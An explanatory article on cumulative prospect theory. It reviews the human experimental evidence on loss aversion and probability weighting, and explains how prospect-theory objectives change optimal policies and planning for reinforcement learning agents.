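# Prospect theory and human-like risk preferences in reinforcement learning

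## What is prospect theory, and how does it differ from what a standard learning agent maximises?

Prospect theory is a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) set out the first version, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it into cumulative prospect theory, or CPT. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and act as though rare extreme outcomes were more likely than they are. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns from rewards by trial and error, normally aims to produce agents with none of these traits. Some researchers add them on purpose, either to serve people according to their actual preferences or to predict what people will do. In other cases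 agents acquire them unintentionally, from human data or from the way they learn.

### What the standard agent maximises

At each step of a reinforcement learning task, the agent is in some state (such as a position on a board or the queue lengths at a road junction), takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the new state often depend partly on chance. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which may itself be random. The return is the total reward from one run of the task. Because of chance, the same policy can give different returns on different runs, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a gamble over returns.

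The standard objective ranks these gambles by their mean. For a task of H steps, Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

J(π) = E[r(0) + r(1) + … + r(H − 1)]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E is the average over all the runs that the policy π could produce. The same average, counted from a particular state onwards, gives that state's value, and the value function assigns such a number to every state.

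A standard learning agent maximises its mean return, which does not depend on how spread out the returns are. If one policy returns 50 on every run and another returns 0 or 100 with equal odds, the agent has no reason to prefer either, but most people offered a similar choice in money would have a clear preference.

### Expected utility, and a choice it cannot fit

Expected utility theory, for decades the dominant account of choice under risk in economics, can represent that preference. It gives each outcome x a utility u(x), multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. If u flattens as x grows, the second 50 adds less utility than the first, so a sure 50 beats the coin flip. If u is a straight line, the theory simply ranks options by their means.

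Expected utility theory lets utility be a nonlinear function of money, but it weights each outcome's utility by the outcome's actual probability. This implies a testable condition called independence. If someone prefers gamble A to gamble B, and both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions, they must prefer the mixture containing A. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices in which he claimed many people would violate this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) gives his original version, with prizes of one and five million dollars.

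Kahneman and Tversky tried a milder variant on 72 respondents, using hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds. The median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month at the time. One problem offered a choice between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain sum. The other problem offered a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% took the chance of 2,500. Overall, 61% of respondents made both of these choices.

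The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from each option. If u(0) is set to zero, the first answer requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u(2,500), while the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both answers. The inconsistency lies in how people treat the probabilities, not in the shape of u. A single percentage point seems to matter a great deal when it makes a gain certain, but hardly at all when it raises the chance of a gain from 33% to 34%.

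### The reference point and the gain-loss curve

Prospect theory also changes how outcomes are treated, and another pair of problems from the 1979 paper shows why. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine having received 1,000, then choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In this group, 84% took the sure gain. A second group imagined having received 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In that group, 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same choice in terms of final wealth, between a certain 1,500 and equal chances of 1,000 and 2,000. People had ignored the initial bonus and considered only the gains or losses that followed it.

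The theory therefore measures outcomes from a reference point, x₀. Often that is the status quo, but Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, also list an expected outcome and a satisfaction level as candidates, and the choice can vary with the person and the setting. A curve then turns each distance from the reference point into felt worth. Tversky and Kahneman call this curve the value function, a name that in reinforcement learning already belongs to something else, so "gain-loss utility" is the safer term. In 1992 they gave it this form:

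u(x) = (x − x₀)^0.88 for outcomes at or above the reference point

u(x) = −2.25 × (x₀ − x)^0.88 for outcomes below it

The exponent of 0.88 flattens the curve as gains or losses grow, so the step from 0 to 100 counts for more than the step from 1,000 to 1,100. This favours a sure gain over a gamble, but it favours a gamble over a sure loss, since the second half of a large loss hurts less than the first half. This reversal is called the reflection effect. In the 1979 data, 80% of respondents preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

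The factor of 2.25, usually written λ (lambda), represents loss aversion by making a loss weigh two and a quarter times as much as an equal gain. Both numbers are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble beside a series of sure amounts. The student accepted or rejected each amount, and Tversky and Kahneman used these choices to work out the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the student judged as good as the gamble. Papers on learning agents sometimes wrongly credit the two figures to the 1979 article. Researchers dispute how far the figures hold for other people and other stakes.

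### Weighting the probabilities

A second function, w, replaces probabilities by decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman fitted

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Set γ to 1 and w(p) is simply p. With the fitted values the curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.132 and a 95% chance gets 0.793. For the Allais pattern, what counts is that the last percentage point before certainty carries a weight of about 0.088, and the point between 33% and 34% only about 0.005. Put these weights together with the curve for gains and the formula reproduces both majority choices in the milder variant. It does not reproduce Allais's own million-dollar choices, as it happens, because an exponent of 0.88 makes five million worth about four times as much as one million, and that is enough to make the gamble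 attractive in both problems. Tversky and Kahneman themselves vouch for the weighting formula only between probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.95, and they note that people may greatly overweight a very small chance or neglect it altogether.

The 1979 theory applied w to each outcome's probability roughly separately, for gambles with at most two non-zero outcomes. With more outcomes, this method can greatly overvalue a gamble. In a lottery with twenty prizes (80, 81 and so on up to 99), each with a 5% chance, every 5% becomes 0.132 and the twenty weights add up to about 2.6. The lottery then scores more than twice as high as a sure 100, although every prize is below 100.

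This violates stochastic dominance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, if one gamble gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching any given level or better, it must rank at least as high. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky had got round the problem by supposing that people notice dominated options and discard them before evaluating the rest. The 1992 version builds the principle into the arithmetic, with a device that the economist John Quiggin had proposed ten years earlier. It applies w to cumulative probabilities:

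weight of a gain x = w(chance of x or better) − w(chance of strictly better than x)

Losses are weighted the same way, with "worse" in place of "better". In the twenty-prize lottery, the successive differences now cancel, so the weights sum to w(1), which is 1. The score is therefore a weighted average of the twenty utilities and must fall below that of a sure 100. However, people do sometimes choose a dominated option when the wording hides the dominance, and Tversky and Kahneman admit that the revised theory can no longer account for this.

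Cumulative weighting also gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, even when they are no less likely than the others. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll in which the player wins the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 0.167, but with the fitted parameters the 6-dollar gain gets a weight of 0.239, while the gains of 4 and 2 dollars get only 0.097 and 0.085. Among the losses, the 5-dollar loss similarly gets the most weight. With loss aversion included, the game scores about −1.4, so a person who followed the formula would turn it down, although it pays 50 cents on average.

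### Two gambles worked through

A gamble with a 5% chance of winning 100, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of 5. With the reference point at zero, the gain-loss utility of 100 is 100^0.88, or 57.5, and the 5% chance has a weight of 0.132, so the gamble's CPT value is 7.6. Its certainty equivalent, the sure sum with the same utility, is almost exactly 10, twice the mean. With undistorted probabilities, the curve of the utility function would put the certainty equivalent at 3.3, below the mean. Overweighting the small chance of winning raises it to 10.

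Changing the 5% to 95%, or the gain to a loss, produces what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern:

| Gamble (otherwise nothing) | Mean | Certainty equivalent by the formula | Median of the 25 students | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of +100 | 5 | 10 | 14 | seeking |
| 95% chance of +100 | 95 | 77 | 78 | averse |
| 5% chance of −100 | −5 | −8 | −8 | averse |
| 95% chance of −100 | −95 | −83 | −84 | seeking |

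The 95% rows show the reflection effect again. The 5% rows show the reverse pattern, so the theory can explain why the same person buys both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. The formula's values are close to the medians in three rows but well below the median in the first, where the students valued the unlikely gain even more than their fitted parameters imply.

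None of these gambles mixes gains with losses, so loss aversion plays no part in them: λ multiplies both the gamble and the sure loss and cancels out. It does its work in the second example, a coin flip between winning 100 and losing 100. The weight of an even chance is 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so the CPT value is

0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 2.25 × 57.5 ≈ −35

That figure is in units of subjective value. In money, the flip is as bad as a sure loss of about 22. If λ were 1, the flip's subjective value would be about −2, so nearly all of the aversion comes from λ.

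Under the formula, a coin flip that risks losing 100 becomes acceptable when the prize reaches 274. A λ of 2.25 alone would put the figure at 225, but the flattening value curve for gains raises it to 251, and the slightly heavier weight on the loss adds the rest. The students' median answer was 202, and across four such flips, with between 25 and 150 dollars at risk, they wanted roughly twice the possible loss. The standard parameters were estimated from these same students, yet they overstate the students' reluctance, by about a third in this case. An agent with those parameters will be correspondingly more averse to mixed gambles than the students were.

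### From gambles to returns

An agent's return may take thousands of different values, and for that case it is easier to write the CPT value as an integral. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, who describe their work as the first to combine the two fields, and who had in mind such things as travellers' satisfaction with traffic delays, define it for a random outcome X as

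C(X) = ∫ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Here u⁺ is the felt size of a gain (zero if there is none), u⁻ is the felt size of a loss, already multiplied by λ and counted as a positive number, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. The first integral goes through every level z of felt gain, takes the probability of exceeding that level, distorts it, and adds up the results. For the 5% chance of 100 the probability of exceeding z is 0.05 for every z up to 57.5 and zero beyond, so the integral is 0.132 × 57.5, or 7.6 as before.

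The standard agent is a special case of a CPT agent in which both weighting functions return the probability unchanged, the reference point is zero, and u⁺ and u⁻ are the sizes of the gain and the loss. For any quantity that is never negative, the integral over z of the probability of exceeding z equals the mean. The first integral is therefore the average gain and the second the average loss, each taken over all runs, with zeros for runs without a gain or loss. Their difference is the mean of X, which is the expected return when X is the return. If the probabilities are undistorted but the utility curve stays, the result is an expected-utility agent that measures utility from a reference point.

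The agent's designer has to choose this reference point, which a standard agent doesn't need, and the choice can change which policy the agent prefers. Of the two policies above, the safe one returns 50 for certain and the risky one returns 0 or 100 with equal probability. With the reference point at 0, the standard parameters make the risky policy as good as a sure 37, so the agent chooses the safe one. With the reference point at 100, every return below 100 counts as a loss. The safe policy is then a sure loss of 50, while the risky one is only as bad as a sure loss of 41, so the agent chooses the risky one. The returns and their probabilities are the same in both cases, and an agent that maximises expected return would be indifferent between the policies in both.

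## How solid is the human evidence behind these risk attitudes?

Kahneman and Tversky gave their 1979 problems to groups of 64 to 141 people, mostly students and university staff. The standard parameters come from 25 students. Researchers have since repeated the problems with far more people and mostly got the same results, but estimates of the parameters, especially λ, have been much less stable.

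### The 1979 choices in 19 countries

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They changed little except the sums of money, which they updated and converted into local currency. When all countries were pooled, 94% of the problems replicated. When countries were analysed separately, 81% of 304 tests gave a significant result in the original direction. Overall, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

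Comparisons between problems matter more to the theory than single problems do. An example is the pair of Allais-type choices that no utility function can fit. Of 13 such comparisons, 12 replicated in the pooled data. The exception was a test of the reflection effect, in which respondents split 51 to 49 over the gains and again over the losses, so there was no preference to reverse. Still, the reflection effect was the least reliable of the six effects that Ruggeri and colleagues examined. It replicated in 73% of the tests across countries, while the other five replicated in every country.

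Prospect theory could accommodate 91% of the choices in these comparisons. That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because any choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. The 47% of choices that only prospect theory could explain are a fairer measure. These choices were spread unevenly across people, and the most common number per person was five, so few respondents behaved like the theory's typical decision-maker throughout. Age, gender and other demographic traits didn't consistently predict who would.

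### Prospect theory against learned models

Kahneman and Tversky chose their problems to expose the failures of expected utility, so a replication that uses the same problems is selective in the same way. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on a broader set of 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They paid each participant according to one randomly selected choice.

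Peterson and colleagues then used neural networks to find the best possible version of each theory. For expected utility, a network learned the utility curve from the data, and for prospect theory it also learned the probability weighting. Another network predicted the choice directly from both gambles, with no theory imposed. They trained the models on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others, counting how often each model predicted the option that most people had picked.

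| Model | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

Prospect theory did better than expected utility, but by less than one percentage point. None of 21 other well-known theories outperformed it. The learned weighting function overweighted unlikely outcomes, but much less than classic applications of the theory assume. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their broader range of problems. The cumulative version, which CPT agents use, beat the older version only when the networks had little data, and did slightly worse with the full dataset.

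Most of the unconstrained network's advantage came from evaluating both gambles together. How much an outcome counted depended on what the other gamble offered, whereas CPT scores each gamble independently once the designer fixes the reference point. The mixture model in the table recovers nearly all of the network's accuracy by combining two utility curves, one loss averse and one symmetric, with two probability weighting functions, one of which leaves probabilities undistorted. The properties of the two gambles determine how much each curve and function contributes. On this evidence, loss aversion and probability weighting are both real, but they affect some choices much more than others.

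### How large is λ?

The best-known summary of the evidence on loss aversion, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), combines 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and reports a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. The interval excludes both 1, which would mean no loss aversion, and the standard value of 2.25. In the earlier example of a coin flip that risks losing 100, replacing 2.25 with 1.955 lowers the smallest acceptable prize from 274 to about 234, with the other parameters unchanged.

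That narrow interval describes uncertainty about the average λ, while λ itself normally falls in a far wider range. The working-paper version by Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, lists estimates from 0.04 to 23.46, with a median of 1.69 and about 94% above 1. The fitted distribution has a standard deviation between papers of about 0.74, which implies that the middle 95% of papers lie roughly between 0.9 and 3.8. Differences in study design explained only 14.4% of the variance between observations, so a designer can't simply look up the right value for a given setting.

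The average depends on how it is calculated. In many studies, a few people with very high values pull up the mean. In 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median for the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Unpublished papers gave values about 0.27 lower than published ones, which is the direction expected from publication bias, but the difference is too uncertain to establish it. In an earlier meta-analysis that Brown and colleagues discuss, Walasek and two co-authors fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles and got an average of only 1.31.

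Some of this variation may come from the gambles that experimenters offer. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, started from the idea that people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts they remember. If gains run up to $40 and losses only up to $20, a $10 loss ranks about halfway among the losses, as a $20 gain does among the gains. Someone who judges by rank will treat the two as equal and seem to have a λ of 2.

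Walasek and Stewart therefore varied the ranges of gains and losses. In their first experiment, 358 people recruited online each accepted or rejected 64 hypothetical coin flips. A regression estimated how strongly each person's answers responded to the size of the loss and of the gain, and λ was the first estimate divided by the second. With gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, the median λ was 1.79. When both ranges ended at $20 it was 1.00, and when both ended at $40 it was 1.02. With gains up to $20 and losses up to $40, it was 0.88. A repeat of the experiment gave 1.59, 1.01, 1.02 and 0.81 for the same four conditions. In a laboratory version with real payments, λ was 1.81 when the range of gains was larger and 0.93 when the range of losses was larger, although some loss aversion (1.23) remained when the ranges matched.

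André and De Langhe (2021) dispute the conclusion. In a rejoinder the same year, they restate their objection that the experiment estimated λ from different lotteries in different conditions, so the estimates aren't comparable. One possible reason is that the gain-loss curve flattens as amounts grow. A straight-line regression then finds a shallower slope for whichever range is larger, and λ changes even if nobody's preferences have. With the standard exponent of 0.88, however, this would make λ only about 18% higher in the first lopsided condition than in the reversed one, and the observed λ was twice as high. The curve would have to flatten much more to produce the whole effect, though other differences between the lotteries could also contribute.

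The reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, maintains that the range does affect which gambles people accept. But according to its full title, estimates of λ "are not a reliable measure of loss aversion". The two sides give much the same warning to anyone who wants to put a λ into an agent: a value estimated on one set of gambles may not carry over to another.

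David Gal and Derek Rucker hold that losses outweigh gains in some environments and not in others. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) cites their 2018 review as a synthesis of the evidence against the claim that losses universally weigh twice as much as gains. Gal had argued in 2006 that people who turn down an even coin flip may simply prefer to leave things as they are. When experimenters reword the offer as a choice between the gamble and a guaranteed payoff of zero, the apparent loss aversion shrinks.

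Inertia can't be the whole explanation. Walasek and Stewart's regression included a separate term for a general tendency to accept or reject, and it still gave a λ well above 1 in the condition with the larger gains. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports λ values between 1.25 and 1.45 in every treatment, for low and high stakes alike, contrary to critics' suggestion that loss aversion disappears when little is at stake. If anything, λ was slightly lower when the stakes were high. These results count against the claim that loss aversion is an artefact, but they don't support a λ of 2.25, and a universal ratio looks hard to defend.

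Risk attitudes vary at least as much between individuals as between studies. Earlier work, mostly with students, suggested that 70–90% of people are loss averse. But in three representative US surveys, totaling 3,000 people and using real money, about half were willing to take gambles that included a possible loss and had a negative expected value.

### Odds learned by sampling

Nearly all of these experiments told people the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn the odds from experience, and they then tend to choose differently. Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues compared the two situations in 2004. Some participants read a description of each gamble, while others saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, and then made one choice that counted. Offered a sure 3 or an 80% chance of 4, most of those who read the description took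 the sure 3, much as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents had done with larger sums. Most of those who sampled took the gamble. They behaved as though the 20% chance of nothing counted for less than 20%, whereas prospect theory has people overweight small probabilities. Psychologists call this difference between the two groups the description-experience gap.

Small samples can produce the gap without any distortion of probabilities. If someone presses the button for the 80% gamble seven times, there is a 58% chance that the zero will come up at most once, which is less often than its true rate of one in five. An outcome with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. A person who takes such a sample at face value will usually underrate the rare outcome. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Dirk Wulff and colleagues found the gap across the literature and identified small samples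 as its largest cause. Some of the gap remained when people had seen representative samples, so sampling error isn't the only cause.

Loss aversion may also depend on how people learn the odds. A set of 13 studies in which participants learned outcomes and probabilities by repeated sampling found no evidence of loss aversion.

Like the people with the buttons, a reinforcement learning agent usually learns from sampled rewards, but adding a weighting function doesn't make it behave like them. Sampling can also bias what the agent learns even when it has no risk preference. If an outcome has never occurred in the agent's sample, its estimated probability is zero, and w(0) is zero too. If the agent has sampled enough to estimate a rare outcome correctly, the standard weighting function makes it overweight that outcome, whereas people who learned the odds from a handful of trials would tend to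 underweight it. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the function to people who had read the probabilities. An agent that uses it to predict the behaviour of drivers or shoppers who rely only on their own experience could therefore predict that they will overweight rare outcomes when they actually underweight them.

### Risk or complexity?

It is also unclear whether the experiments measure attitudes to risk. To test this, in 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries presented as sets of boxes with money in them, where the payment was the content of one box drawn at random. He also asked them to value riskless copies, which paid the average content of all the boxes for certain. Valuing a riskless copy correctly only requires arithmetic, yet people's valuations showed much the same distortions as for the lotteries, including apparent probability weighting where there were no probabilities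 and apparent loss aversion where nobody could lose. People who showed a pattern in one task also tended to show it in the other.

Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory describes consists of mistakes people make with complicated options. Critics reply that many participants misunderstood the instructions and treated the riskless copies as lotteries. If so, the similar answers show only that participants thought the tasks were similar. Another difficulty for Oprea's conclusion is that, in the US surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. One would not expect this if loss aversion were simply an error in calculation, although probability weighting could still be one.

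### Choosing one set of parameters

Most of this matters to a designer because an agent often behaves differently across the plausible values of λ. Suppose a safe policy leaves a user exactly at the reference point, while a risky one has equal chances of gaining 200 or losing 100. With the standard curves and weights, the agent should choose the risky policy if λ is below 1.71 and the safe one if it is above. It should therefore choose the safe policy at both the standard value of 2.25 and the meta-analytic mean of 1.955. It should choose the risky policy by a narrow margin at the median estimate of 1.69, and by a wide one at the 1.31 from the reanalysis of raw data.

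A more accurate estimate of the average would not solve the problem, because users fall on both sides of the threshold. An agent with λ fixed at 1.955 would reject the risky policy for everyone, including the many people who would have accepted it. The error is smaller if the designer only wants to predict a crowd's average behavior, but even then the average of people's choices may not match the choice of a person with average parameters.

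A designer who needs a single set of parameters could estimate it from the people the agent will serve, using gambles with the same range of gains and losses as the task and letting people learn the odds as they normally would. If that is impractical, training the agent at several values of λ, perhaps from 1 to 2.5, would at least show whether the chosen policy depends on that value. Neither method separates people's preferences from their mistakes, and whether an agent should copy the mistakes is a separate question.

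## What does optimal behaviour look like under a prospect-theory objective?

Once the designer has settled on a reference point, a curve and weighting functions, the agent still needs something to maximise. Prashanth and colleagues used the CPT value of the whole return, and Lepel and Barakat do the same:

maximise over π: C(r(0) + r(1) + … + r(H − 1))

The agent adds up the rewards first and applies C once, to the total. (Applying prospect theory at every step is a different problem with different solutions.)

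An agent that maximises expected return in a finite task always has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state and time step. An agent with the CPT objective may have no optimal policy of this form. It may do better by randomising between actions, and it may need to know how much reward it has already collected. The usual planning method, which works backwards from the last step, is also no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

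### When a coin flip beats both options

Suppose option A pays 0, while option B pays 100 with a 1% chance and otherwise loses 3. For simplicity, let the reference point be 0 and the gain-loss utility be linear on each side of it. Let λ be 2.25, and let γ be 0.61 for both gains and losses.

| Policy | Chance of +100 (weight) | Chance of −3 (weight) | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
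| Always B | 1% (0.055) | 99% (0.912) | −0.6 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.5% (0.037) | 49.5% (0.418) | +0.9 |

The last row comes from 100 × 0.0372 − 2.25 × 3 × 0.418. Compared with always playing B, the coin halves the chance of each outcome. The weight on the gain falls only to about two thirds of its previous value, because the weighting function exaggerates very small chances, while the weight on the loss falls to less than half. The gain then outweighs the loss. The best coin picks B about 64% of the time, for a CPT value of 0.96. An agent that maximised expected return would never play B, which loses 1.97 on average.

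Without probability weighting this could not happen. If the agent plays B with probability q and the probabilities are undistorted, then

value of the mixture = q × (value of B) + (1 − q) × (value of A)

This is a straight line in q, so no mixture can beat the better of the two options. Bending the utility curve changes the values of A and B, but the line between them stays straight. Preferences satisfy "betweenness" if a mixture of two gambles never ranks above the better one or below the worse one. Phade and Anantharam (2020) proved in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* that CPT preferences satisfy betweenness only when both weighting functions leave every probability unchanged.

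Curvature can still hide the effect in a particular case. With the full standard parameters, including the exponent of 0.88, the fair coin is worth about −0.5, which is worse than A. Raising the prize from 100 to 150 restores the effect, with B worth −1.0 and the coin worth +0.4.

Lepel and Barakat's own proof uses a more extreme weighting function, which gives the best 10% of outcomes half of the total weight. One action pays 1 for certain, and the other pays 0 or 1.5 with equal odds. The two actions have CPT values of 1 and 1.08, but a policy that takes the risky action 20% of the time has a CPT value of 1.19. An agent they trained on this problem came close to that 80/20 mixture, and got closer when each update used more sample runs.

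Randomising doesn't always help. Phade and Anantharam give an example of two gambles that each have a CPT value of 2.000, but whose 50/50 mixture has a value of only 1.985. Randomising also requires commitment. If the coin selects B, the agent holds a gamble worth −0.6 and would rather switch to A, which is worth 0. Phade and Anantharam therefore assume that a device or a trusted party carries out the result without consulting the player again.

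Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) showed in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that randomised or history-based policies can also do better outside prospect theory, when the objective combines the mean and the variance of the return.

### What the agent has to remember

Prospect theory evaluates the final total relative to the reference point, so the best action can depend on how far ahead or behind the agent already is, which the state may not include. Take a two-step task with the reference point at 100 and the standard parameters. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal odds, regardless of what the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between a sure 50 and a gamble that gives 0 or 100 with equal odds. The state in the second step is the same whichever reward the first step gave.

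| Choice after a first reward of 0 | Choice after a first reward of 100 | CPT value of the return |
|---|---|---|
| sure 50 | sure 50 | −18.8 |
| gamble | gamble | −21.3 |
| gamble | sure 50 | −24.9 |
| sure 50 | gamble | −15.2 |

A policy based only on the state and the time step has to treat both cases the same way, so it can't do better than about −18.8. A policy that also uses the first reward can reach −15.2.

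Lepel and Barakat prove that in a longer task the agent needs only the current state, the time step and the reward accumulated so far. For any policy that uses the full history, there is another that uses only these three inputs and gives exactly the same distribution of returns. The two policies have the same CPT value because it depends only on that distribution.

The proof constructs the second policy from the first. For each combination of state, time and accumulated reward, the new policy picks actions at random, using the original policy's overall action frequencies across all histories that lead to that combination. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the new accumulated reward is the old one plus the latest reward. So if the two policies reach each combination with the same probability at one step, they also do so at the next, and so on to the end.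 The proof assumes that the state and action determine the reward, but a designer can meet this condition by adding intermediate states that represent the possible random rewards.

The new policy may be random even if the original was not, and memory cannot always replace randomisation. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) describes a 2017 result by He and colleagues that a casino gambler with CPT preferences can sometimes get a strictly higher CPT value by randomising based on current winnings than by remembering every previous bet but never randomising.

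Adding accumulated reward to the state predates its use with CPT. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces the technique to Bäuerle and Ott, who applied it in 2011 to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over some worst fraction of runs. Because accumulated reward can take a continuum of values, the agent has far more situations to learn about. For objectives such as CVaR, *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that rounding the accumulated reward to a grid loses little performance.

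Under expected utility, some agents can do without this extra information. Let the utility of a total x be 1 − e^(−βx), and suppose the agent has already collected z and will collect a further R. Then

u(z + R) = 1 − e^(−βz) × e^(−βR)

The past reward z multiplies every action's expected utility by the same positive factor, so it cannot change which action is best. Bäuerle and Rieder showed in 2014 that, among continuous increasing utilities, only exponential and linear ones guarantee an optimal policy that depends only on state and time.

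Probability weighting removes that guarantee. In Lepel and Barakat's counterexample, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second offers a choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The utility is 1 − e^(−x/2), and the weighting function again favours the top 10% of outcomes. The best policy that ignores the first reward gambles 40% of the time and has a CPT value of 0.616. A policy that never gambles after a 0, and gambles 40% of the time after a 1, reaches 0.625. The highest total, 3, is possible only after a first reward of 1, and gambling 40% of the time from there gives that total a probability of exactly 10%. The improvement is small and the weighting function is artificial, but the example is enough to disprove the guarantee.

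### Why working backwards fails

A standard agent that knows how its environment works can find the best policy by starting at the last step. It finds the best final action in every state, records the resulting value, and uses these values to choose the action one step earlier. The Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that may follow, makes this possible. It depends on two properties of averages. Write r for a known immediate reward and R′ for everything that comes later, and suppose the next state is s₁ with probability p₁ or s₂ with probability p₂:

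E[r + R′] = r + E[R′]

E[R′] = p₁ × E[R′ from s₁] + p₂ × E[R′ from s₂]

The CPT value has neither property. The first fails because the effect of a reward depends on the agent's distance from the reference point, so C(r + R′) does not generally equal r + C(R′). Including the accumulated reward in the state fixes this, because the agent can then evaluate only the final total.

It does not repair the second. Suppose the agent reaches some state with probability p and there faces a probability q of a loss with felt size u. With undistorted probabilities, the loss contributes

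p × q × u = p × (q × u)

so the agent can calculate q × u in the later state and multiply by p afterwards. With weighting, the loss contributes w(p × q) × u when seen from the start, but the backward calculation gives p × w(q) × u. These are generally different. If p and q are both one half, the standard weighting function for losses gives w(0.25) = 0.294, whereas half of w(0.5) is only 0.227.

In the two-step task above, this difference reverses the plan. An agent working backwards starts with the second choice. If it has collected nothing, a sure 50 would leave it 50 short of the reference point, with a CPT value of −70.4, while the gamble has a value of −58.8, so it gambles. If it has collected 100, the sure 50 has a value of 31.3 and the gamble 24.2, so it takes the sure 50. Each choice is correct on its own, but together they form the plan in the table's third row, which is the worst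 of the four. The best plan makes the opposite choice in both cases.

Viewed from the start, gambling after a 0 carries a 25% chance of finishing 100 short. This contributes −38.0 to the CPT value, which is worse than the −31.9 from a 50% chance of finishing 50 short, because CPT gives smaller probabilities disproportionate weight. The same effect favours gambling after a 100. An agent following the best plan will therefore prefer to deviate from it at the second step.

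Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of future returns for each state and action, instead of only the mean. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that this helps an agent evaluate a fixed policy by other measures, at least approximately. But the paper also proves that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting of later rewards, backward planning can exactly optimise only the mean and exponential utilities, even with the full distributions, so an agent with a CPT objective has to search for its policy in some other way.

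### How distortion risk measures differ

Finance and insurance also use probability weighting, in a family of objectives called distortion risk measures, which includes CVaR. Vijayan and Prashanth (2021) train agents to maximise these measures in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*. Like CPT, distortion risk measures reweight cumulative probabilities, so maximising them can also require a randomised policy. Lepel and Barakat's coin example applies equally well to a distortion risk measure because it has linear utility and no losses.

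These measures have no reference point. If every return rises by 100, the value of every policy rises by 100 and the ranking stays the same. A CPT agent with a fixed reference point may choose differently after the same increase, just as it may when its reference point moves.

Without a reference point, gains and losses can't receive separate treatment either. A distortion risk measure has a single distortion function g, and written in CPT form it requires

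w⁻(p) = g(p) and w⁺(p) = 1 − g(1 − p)

Under a distortion risk measure, the designer's choice of weights for losses also determines the weights for gains. If g is the standard weighting function with γ = 0.61, a 5% chance of the worst loss gets a weight of 0.132, but a 5% chance of the best gain must get 1 − 0.793 = 0.207. Lepel and Barakat point out that CPT, unlike a distortion risk measure, lets a designer combine strong pessimism about rare losses with only mild optimism about rare gains.

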